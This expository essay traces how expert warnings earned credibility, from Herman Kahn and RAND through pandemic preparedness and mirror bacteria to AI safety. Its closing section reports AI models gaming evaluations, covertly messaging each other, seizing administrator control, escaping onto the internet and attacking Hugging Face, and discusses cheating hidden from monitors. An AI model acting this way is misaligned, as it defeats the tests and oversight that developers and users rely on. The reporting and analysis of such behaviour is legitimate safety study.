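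Scientists could measure blast and fallout, and engineers could test a shelter. But Kahn's recovery times also depended on whether the survivors would cooperate, whether a government would last and whether farms and factories could get what they needed. No country had experience of this. Kahn also left out nuclear winter, which nobody had yet proposed, so he could not vary his assumptions about it the way Wohlstetter's team could vary its estimate of Soviet bombs. If a large war would ruin harvests for years, his recovery times are much too short, even if the rest of his arithmetic is right.

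He also speculated about how leaders would behave short of all-out war. In February 1961, The Harvard Crimson described one of his scenarios, in which the Soviet Union sinks American missile submarines one at a time because destroying them all at once would bring retaliation. Such scenarios can help a planner notice a possibility he had overlooked, but not judge how likely it is.

Some reviewers thought Kahn had gone beyond what he was qualified to judge. One in The New York Review of Books admired the book's "pace-setting brilliance" on atomic strategy but called it politically naive, the work of a mathematician and physicist, not a political philosopher. Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, granted that civil defence could save lives and said the only problem was one of degree, since a nuclear war would kill very few people if everyone had first moved to the moon.

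Kahn also had defenders. Kirkus Reviews' *Thinking About the Unthinkable* predicted that his next book might change the minds of honest people in the disarmament movement. The publisher of *On Thermonuclear War* credits it with causing "serious revision" of strategy on both sides of the Iron Curtain, which is a large claim for one book. Arms Control Wonk (2009) defended Kahn against mockery but called the Cold War literature on escalation, which he exemplified, "deeply flawed" because it relied so heavily on leaders behaving rationally.

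Kahn advised the Defense Department, the civil defence office and the Atomic Energy Commission, but his effect on what they did is less clear. President Kennedy asked Congress for more money for fallout shelters in July 1961, but a crisis over Berlin had just made war seem closer. The United States never built a shelter system on the scale Kahn wanted.

### Results, patronage or a lack of rivals?

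RAND's founders promised it access to the Air Force in 1946, before it had any track record. RAND wrote its first report, on the feasibility of a space satellite, in three weeks because General Curtis LeMay knew that the Navy had commissioned its own studies, and it finished two days before them. The report proved right, but the first satellite did not fly until 1957, when RAND had already been advising the Air Force for eleven years.

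Good results do help explain why officers accepted particular advice. An Air Force committee spent months examining a draft of the basing study. James Digby, who worked at RAND for 40 years, attributes RAND's credibility to the detailed technical work behind its recommendations. RAND also told the Air Force, its patron, things that many officers did not want to hear, which in Sobel's terms is evidence of honesty as well as competence.

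Secrecy limited competing analyses. The basing study was top secret until 1962, so Blackett could not have examined it when he first criticised RAND's work. Other groups inside the Air Force studied the problem, and the 1956 report cites several that also found SAC vulnerable. But an outsider who doubted RAND's figures lacked comparable access to war plans and intelligence.

RAND's influence later spread beyond the Air Force. Robert McNamara closely read a RAND book on defence economics just before he became defence secretary in 1961. He hired Charles Hitch, who co-wrote it, along with Henry Rowen of the basing study and other analysts, and they used RAND's methods to question the armed services' proposals. This strained RAND's relations with the Air Force, so Air Force patronage can hardly explain RAND's wider influence. McNamara seems to have wanted the methods, which RAND had publicised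 through its published work.

The anniversary volume lists other correct judgements, including a warning that NASA had badly misjudged the Space Shuttle's cost and capability. It says that some ideas "reached too far" but describes few of them in detail. Because the volume is RAND's own commemorative book, it is a poor source for RAND's complete record.

### RAND and artificial intelligence

RAND became prominent in AI policy after Jason Matheny took over as its president in July 2022. He had directed a research agency for US intelligence and worked on technology and national security in President Biden's White House. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models and the results of safety tests. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped shape the order, including the reporting rules. RAND defended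 this as the kind of advice it routinely gives governments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, for work on AI and biological security. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it had long supported researchers who think AI might threaten human survival. Critics said RAND's trusted name was helping a wealthy donor's fears influence government, and others have since made the same charge against AI evaluators.

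Many Air Force officers disliked the conclusions of the basing study that the Air Force had paid for, whereas RAND's support for closer oversight of AI suited its new funder. The AI advice is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement, though the grants do not show that it was wrong. Matheny's experience in government probably did more for RAND's access than the 1950s basing study, but RAND's long history of secret defence work must have reassured officials.

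Members of Congress also questioned the quality of the research. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up an AI safety institute. They complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another and had not exposed their findings to enough criticism from outside experts. Press reports linked the letter to the agency's plans to work with RAND.

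A month later, RAND published a more checkable study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), in which Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of three to play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams could use the internet and an AI language model, and others only the internet. Each member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored how workable the plans were. The teams with AI had no statistically significant advantage. With about a dozen teams in the main comparison, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

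In October 2023, RAND reported that language models offered guidance that could help someone plan such an attack, and newspapers repeated the warning. Three months later, it published a reassuring result. That counts in its favour, because an alarming result would have suited its earlier message and its funder's concerns.

The experiment is now out of date, since it tested models from 2023. In 2025 Brent and McKelvey, also at RAND, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models could guide people through difficult laboratory work and that earlier assessments had underestimated the danger. They relied on conversations with the models and did not run a controlled comparison. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make biological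 weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July.

Laboratory evidence has been less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So by mid-2025 models contained a great deal of knowledge that would be useful to an attacker, but they had not made many novices competent at laboratory work. The trial does not cover the stronger models released since then.

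RAND has also extended its research from biological attacks to human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be extremely difficult, but they could not rule it out. Unlike Kahn's table, their report gave no precise figures for the outcome. It listed abilities an AI system would need, such as surviving without people to maintain its machines and persuading or deceiving people to avoid detection. Researchers can look for some of these abilities in existing systems, although finding them would not show that extinction was likely.

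## Pandemic preparedness bodies before and after COVID-19

Pandemics, unlike human extinction, have happened before. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 killed millions of people, so by the 1970s specialists had good reason to expect another, though they could not predict when it would start or how deadly it would be. Health authorities have twice acted on such a warning and then had to explain why the disaster did not come.

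### Swine flu in 1976

In January and February 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Richard Krause recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) that government scientists thought it was a swine virus descended from the 1918 strain. One or two soldiers died, and the other cases were mild.

The virologist Edwin Kilbourne predicted a pandemic in The New York Times on 13 February 1976, the same day he learned that samples from Fort Dix were on their way to his laboratory. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), he said that influenza pandemics came every 11 years. That pattern was based on only a few dates, and after the 1968 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) didn't declare another influenza pandemic until 2009, 41 years later.

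Kilbourne had a strong, verifiable record of breeding fast-growing versions of flu viruses for vaccine manufacturers, and his laboratory soon produced one from the Fort Dix virus. But skill at growing a virus is poor evidence that someone can predict whether it will spread. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006), Kilbourne says he sat on committees advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and President Gerald Ford, and was "unyielding" that the country should vaccinate people at once rather than stockpile the vaccine. In March 1976, Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States.

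Vaccination began in October and reached about 43 million people. No cases appeared outside Fort Dix. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early figures suggested it was about seven times as common among them as among the unvaccinated, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, and the government suspended the programme after ten weeks. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history, puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 430 cases.

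The next administration replaced David Sencer, the CDC's director, and commissioned an inquiry from Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a public health researcher. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised specialists for being overconfident in theories built on little evidence, and officials for deciding too much too early. In March the officials had needed to decide only whether to make the vaccine, but they also committed to using it.

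A warning that turns out to be wrong can still have been reasonable. Suppose there had been a 1 in 50 chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, and vaccination would have saved half of them. The programme would then have saved 5,000 lives on average, far more than the vaccine was likely to take. Kilbourne's objection to a stockpile was also stronger than his critics acknowledged. At the pace the programme achieved, vaccinating the whole population would have taken nearly a year, and influenza can cross a country in weeks. His position was weakest in the autumn. Nobody had found the virus anywhere else for months, which was good evidence that the danger had shrunk, but officials went ahead with the programme.

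### The 2009 pandemic

In June 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of another influenza virus from pigs. The declaration meant the virus was spreading in several parts of the world, and WHO described its severity as moderate. Many governments bought vaccines and antiviral drugs. Britain alone spent about £1 billion, according to *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting*. The paper also describes links between drug manufacturers and members of WHO's advisory committees. By February 2010, laboratories had confirmed only about 16,000 deaths worldwide.

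Critics unfairly compared that figure with the millions who died in earlier pandemics. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* points out that historians count every death above the normal level during a pandemic, whereas laboratories test only a fraction of the people who die. In 2012 a team led by CDC researchers estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range roughly 150,000 to 575,000). This is similar to the toll of an ordinary flu season, although far more of the victims were under 65. WHO correctly said that the virus would spread everywhere and that it was moderate, but governments had prepared for something much worse.

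The inquiries disagreed about how much blame WHO deserved. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. WHO's member states had an outside committee review the response, chaired by Fineberg, who had experience of such inquiries. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, the agency's own account, the committee found shortcomings but no evidence of misconduct, and made 15 recommendations. The committee also criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which had made suspicions about drug companies harder to answer. Its 2011 report warned that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic".

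Newspapers, lawsuits and official inquiries kept these two episodes in the public memory for years, whereas people are unlikely to hear afterwards that a tornado warning was false. In October 2020, ten months into the COVID-19 pandemic, *Systems Thinking About SARS-CoV-2* cited WHO's supposed overestimates of SARS, avian flu and swine flu as grounds for doubting how severe the new disease was.

The accusations after 2009 may also have made WHO more cautious about declaring emergencies, as *COVID-19*, a review of its leadership, suggests. WHO waited until August 2014 to declare one over Ebola in West Africa, five months after Guinea reported the outbreak. In January 2020 it put off a decision on the new coronavirus for a week, though an independent panel later concluded that it could have declared an emergency at the first meeting. This resembles Morris's model, in which an honest adviser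 plays down a danger now in order to be heard later. But WHO also depends on the cooperation of the countries where outbreaks start, which would make it slow to raise an alarm regardless of what happened in 2009.

### The warnings of 2019

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up a year earlier, published its first report, *A World at Risk*. The report described "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy (quoted in The Independent, *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions*). The death toll came from scaling up the 1918 pandemic to today's population. The report's summary listed seven urgent actions, including more money for vaccine research and a system for sharing the genetic sequences of new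 pathogens, and set targets for September 2020.

On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, an exercise in which business leaders and officials responded to a fictional pandemic of a new coronavirus that killed 65 million people. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) published seven recommendations from the exercise on 17 January, when the real coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan. A week later it had to explain in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that the scenario had not been a prediction. Conspiracy theorists soon treated the exercise as proof that its organisers had planned the pandemic, which shows that people do not always trust a source more when its scenario comes true.

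Six days after the exercise, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, published the Global Health Security Index, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average was 40.2, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first, with 83.5.

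Foreseeing that a pandemic will come some day takes little skill, even if these warnings look remarkable in hindsight. Four influenza pandemics had struck in the previous hundred years or so, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Someone who knew only those dates, and assumed that pandemics strike at random at that average rate, would have given about a one in three chance of another within ten years. Even a perfect forecaster who correctly predicted a pandemic within a specific ten-year period would therefore have earned a likelihood ratio of no more than 3. The monitoring board named no period and gave no probability, so its success counts for less.

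The board deserves some credit for expecting a respiratory disease and for correctly saying that countries lacked the means to share vaccines fairly. Its death figure was too high for COVID-19, which WHO estimates caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the figure described a possible pandemic, and a milder one does not refute it.

Foreseeing which countries would cope is harder, and the index offered something much closer to a forecast that others could check.

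### Did the index predict who would cope?

The index's makers hoped that governments would notice their own weaknesses. In February 2020, President Trump instead cited it as reassurance, telling reporters that "the United States, we're rated No. 1", as Crosswalk's *U.S. Is Best-Prepared Country to Handle a Pandemic, 2019 Study Finds* (2020) reports. He described Johns Hopkins as "highly respected", and the institution's reputation had helped the index reach him.

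The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that ranking first did not mean the United States was adequately prepared. The country ranked 175th on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government. Both weaknesses were in the original index, but a reader who saw only the total score would have missed them.

Early comparisons with COVID-19 deaths reflected badly on the preparedness scores. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per million people, though the correlation was weak (0.31, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). Once they took other factors into account, a country's score did not predict its death rate, while each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over went with a death rate about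 10% higher. The scores also did little to explain how quickly countries detected their first case. Countries with more travellers from China detected one sooner.

Age matters because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. These countries also tend to count their dead more completely. Suppose the virus kills 1% of people over 65 in a reference country and 0.05% of everyone else. The table applies those rates to two imaginary countries and assumes the younger one records only a tenth of its deaths, the share suggested by a study of bodies in Zambia.

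| Per 100,000 people | Older country (20% over 65) | Younger country (4% over 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 240 | 18 |
| Actual deaths | 240 | 176 |
| Deaths expected at the reference country's rates | 240 | 88 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.0 | 2.0 |

By the reported figures, the older country did more than 13 times worse. After both corrections, it did twice as well.

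Real data show a similar but much smaller shift. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* finds that 300 days into each country's epidemic, a score ten points higher was associated with about 3% more reported deaths. After a correction for missing deaths, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after a further correction for age, with 10% fewer. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance. The early results also depended on where the virus had arrived first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among large European Union countries and Britain, the correlation between scores and death rates moved from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, likewise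 attribute the paradox largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

The most favourable studies use *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared index scores with excess deaths in 183 countries. The correlation was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 afterwards, which means that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths after the adjustment. Three of the eight authors worked at NTI, but the paper also reports that this link disappeared when the team replaced its main source of death estimates, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), with figures from WHO or The Economist.

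All three sets of figures rely on statistical models for countries that do not register most deaths. In countries with low scores, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's, so the index looks good or useless depending on whose estimate of uncounted deaths is right. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson use estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates, so their results do not resolve this. They find that outside island countries, a score ten points higher would cut excess deaths from 100 to about 73 per 100,000, even after allowing for income and corruption. On islands the score made no difference, but islands did much better on average, probably because they could close their borders.

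*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of missing records by covering only the 59 countries with complete monthly figures. Higher scores on the index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened and mostly lost statistical significance when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. Much of the original link reflected the difference between richer and poorer countries. Ledesma and colleagues, for example, rank the United States only 41st of 57 high-income countries after adjusting for age.

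One part of the index, the "risk environment" category, did well in all three of these studies. It covers matters such as government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence in leaders. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) found no link between overall scores and rates of infection or death among the infected, but found fewer infections where people trusted one another and their government. They estimate that, if trust caused the difference, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people might have prevented 40% of infections.

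So the index's makers had measured something that mattered but gave it too little weight in the total score. The evidence that the total score predicted deaths is mixed, and it depends on corrections that researchers chose after seeing the early results. Correcting for age and missing deaths is clearly right in principle. But climate modellers had published the emissions assumptions that later researchers used to correct their forecasts, whereas the index's makers had not said in advance which outcome would count as success. Ledesma and colleagues write that they never intended the index as a predictive model. That may be so, but the index cannot build much of a track record without a test it could fail.

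### What governments did after COVID-19

Governments had only about three months to act on the warnings of 2019 before the outbreak began. They did a good deal afterwards, but little of that can be credited to the warnings. Millions of deaths and closed schools gave officials a much stronger reason to prepare than any report could, even if they had never heard of the monitoring board.

In 2022 the World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund to help poorer countries prepare. Its first pledges totaled about $2 billion, while WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed another $10.5 billion in international finance every year. The European Union created an agency for health emergencies in 2021, and the US Congress created a White House office for pandemic policy, which opened in 2023. By mid-2025 the second Trump administration had left that office without staff. That August it also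 cancelled nearly $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public fastest during the pandemic.

In its May 2026 news release, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, the monitoring board said that the world is not safer than it was a decade ago and that development aid is falling to levels last seen in 2009. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected poor countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. Scientific American's report on the finding stated that the world is more at risk than before COVID-19. The board exists to warn and might be expected to reach this conclusion, but the figures on aid and vaccines are easy to check. The board asked governments to set up a permanent monitor of pandemic risk, since its own mandate ends in 2026.

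Governments have gone further in law. They agreed changes to the International Health Regulations in 2024, and on 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, according to WHO. But countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations.

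Governments had meant to finish the annex by May 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the treaty's architects warned in September about further delay. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes continuing disputes that month over which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should supervise it. In November a Brazilian negotiator spoke of considerable progress, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. None of these disputes is about whether another pandemic will come, and even full trust in scientists' warnings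 would not settle who should give up what.

The United States has left the negotiations. President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from WHO in July 2020, President Biden reversed the decision in January 2021, and Trump ordered withdrawal again on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The order blamed WHO for mishandling COVID-19 and for failing to show independence from its member states. Critics had accused WHO of acting too quickly in 2010, but it lost its largest funder partly over complaints that it had been too slow and too trusting of China in 2020.

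Trust in health experts also fell, at least in the United States. In Pew Research Center surveys, 87% of Americans had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in October 2023 and 76% a year later. KFF, a health research organisation, found that the share who trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in 2023 to 50% in late 2025. By then the health secretary was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines who had dismissed the agency's vaccine advisers, so some of those who lost trust had believed the CDC until then. These figures are weak evidence of whether the warnings of 2019 had been right, because people were judging school closures, changing advice about masks and, later, the new leadership.

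### Mirror bacteria

Four years after COVID-19 vaccines arrived, biologists warned about mirror bacteria, a danger with no precedent. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) suggests in the RAND publication *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

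In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group asked funders not to support work to create such bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. It supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful medicines.

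Part of this argument is verifiable, because researchers can test how immune cells react to single mirror molecules. The claim that a whole mirror organism could survive and spread in the wild is speculative, and the group wants nobody to run the obvious experiment. The group included Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, whose records in molecular biology support the first part much better than the second. For the second, it relied more on its immunologists and ecologists, who also had no mirror organism to study.

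The warning spread quickly. Scientists discussed it at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 2025 and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary moratorium. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes the international scientific community taking up the subject. By June 2026, some scientists were pushing to ban or heavily restrict mirror-life research, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). Glickstein wrote the RAND guide for officials who might come across the topic in briefings or research proposals.

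Existing rules are badly suited to the task. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026), drawing on a report by the US National Academies, argues that regulators should judge engineered cells by what they can do, because rules based on known organisms and genetic sequences may miss new ones. Such rules may also miss mirror bacteria, which can hardly appear on a list of known pathogens. The warning has so far brought its authors attention and access and led to wide agreement that nobody should make these organisms, but it has not led to a binding international ban. Its effect on what people do is hard to measure because nobody can make mirror bacteria yet.

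A popular explanation for its success is that some of the authors spoke against their own interest. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. A 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster and colleagues supports the general idea. They found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less.

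Listeners can also reasonably give such a warning extra weight. Suppose a scientist who hopes to build something would warn against it with probability 0.4 if it were dangerous and 0.05 if it were not, while a professional campaigner would warn with probability 0.9 or 0.6. If a listener initially thought the danger 5% likely, the scientist's warning would raise that to about 30% and the campaigner's to about 7%. But the 38 signatures represented fewer than 38 independent judgements, and most signatories had no mirror-cell project to lose. Those who did have one made only a modest sacrifice, because the goal was at least a decade away and they could continue their other research. People who warn about a product while continuing to build it, as some AI company staff do, give up even less.

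Other warnings about research suggest that the cost of complying matters more than who gives the warning.

| Warning | Did it come from people doing the work? | What it asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard's petition on the atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes | Not using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms | The United States used it within weeks |
| Letter on combining DNA from different species, 1974 | Yes | A pause in some experiments | Scientists paused, and US guidelines followed in 1976 |
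| Statement on making viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Mostly not | A halt to some experiments | The US government paused new funding for three years |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Some of it | Not making an organism that nobody can make yet | Wide agreement, no binding ban |

Szilard and his colleagues had built the bomb and had good reason to be heard, but they were asking a government at war to hold back its most powerful weapon. The scientists who objected to risky virus experiments in 2014 were mostly outsiders to that work, and they still got a pause, helped by a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer. Four cases picked from memory are weak evidence, but they fit the history of ozone better than the idea that self-sacrifice persuades. Speaking against one's interest probably helps a warning get heard, but whether people follow it depends more on how easy it is to comply.

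The agreement on mirror bacteria has not yet faced much resistance from anyone with a lot to lose, but some is beginning to emerge over the intermediate steps. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules in China, has argued that broad limits would block useful research, and supporters of the warning disagree about where the limits should be. If mirror molecules become profitable medicines, the same restrictions will cost far more than they do today.

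## AI safety organisations between near-term and catastrophic risk

AI researchers can experiment on today's systems while they worry about later ones, whereas nobody can yet study a mirror bacterium. AI researchers can therefore choose between two ways of presenting the danger. *Near-term framing* focuses on harms and failures people can observe now or soon, such as a biased hiring program or a model that cheats on a test. *Catastrophic framing* focuses on mass death, loss of human control or extinction. AI safety organisations have moved between the two since 2015, and governments have lately preferred to talk about security.

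### Problems that researchers could test

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides this research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities cover jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and technical work on making systems reliable. The long-term priorities extend the technical work to systems that might one day outperform people at most cognitive tasks. One of the short-term questions, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", matters far more if the system is more intelligent than its builder.

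Russell and colleagues did not say that such systems were coming soon. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument is reasonable as long as the research costs little. The Rutherford story is weaker evidence, because it is a single memorable mistake, and few people remember the technologies that experts were right to dismiss.

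*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities, moved further towards near-term framing. It argued that invoking superintelligent machines could lead to needlessly speculative and imprecise discussions, so it set out five problems that researchers could study straight away. It illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

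| Problem | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because people can check only a few of its decisions |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
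| Distributional shift | It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory |

A researcher could work on any of these without believing that AI threatened humanity. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned such problems into simple computer games. In one, a program earns points for reaching a goal but has to push a box out of the way. A separate score, hidden from the program, drops by 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner, where it can't be pushed out.

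Amodei and colleagues also addressed the larger danger, noting that a system has an incentive to coerce or harm a person whose judgement determines its reward. They expected reward hacking to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex, a forecast that others could check.

### Reward hacking, from games to cyberattacks

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. It can happen when developers cannot measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it. For example, they might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, because a robot that uses more bleach has usually cleaned more. But training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the robot can earn it fastest by pouring bleach down the drain.

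For years the known examples of reward hacking were harmless. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a program that steered a racing boat in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Another held a simulated claw in front of a ball so that a human judge would think the claw had grasped it. Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. The institute has an interest in alarming examples, but most of the ones he cites come from AI companies or researchers elsewhere.

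Unlike the boat program, which had no information about what its designers wanted, language models can usually identify what people want from them, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, it answered no every time.

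On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs, and did so equally often when the instructions included "Please do not cheat". When METR told it to use only methods the designer had probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19 runs, though a difference that small could be chance. Across one broad set of tasks, however, METR detected cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs.

By 2026 cheating was common enough to spoil measurements. METR (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's *time horizon*, METR's term for the length of task that a model completes half the time, depended mostly on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

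| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Evaluators earn credibility by producing measurements that others can repeat, which is much harder when a model cheats.

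In July 2026 the cheating reached other companies. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed, then closed the gaps and kept training the models. Days later they found another way to communicate, broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

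The 2016 forecast has partly come true. Cheating has become more sophisticated as models have improved, but Rogero finds that studies disagree about whether better models cheat more often. Studies can disagree even about a single model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem that users had reported. But the software company Cursor, in an audit that Rogero cites, judged that the same model had retrieved a known answer in 63% of its successful solutions on another test. The two tests probably gave the model different opportunities to cheat, and people also disagree about what counts as cheating.

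The newest models from some companies cheat far less, at least on the available tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

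This is good news unless some models have learned to hide their cheating. METR warned in June 2025 that penalising a model each time a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. A year later, METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less.

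If a high rate of cheating is reassuring and a low one is worrying, a critic may wonder what evidence could change METR's mind. METR has a good partial answer, which it gave before the low scores arrived. An honest model and one that cheats undetectably would both score close to zero, so evaluators cannot distinguish them by that score. But someone still has to specify a result that would settle the matter, and METR thinks settling it would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators seldom get.

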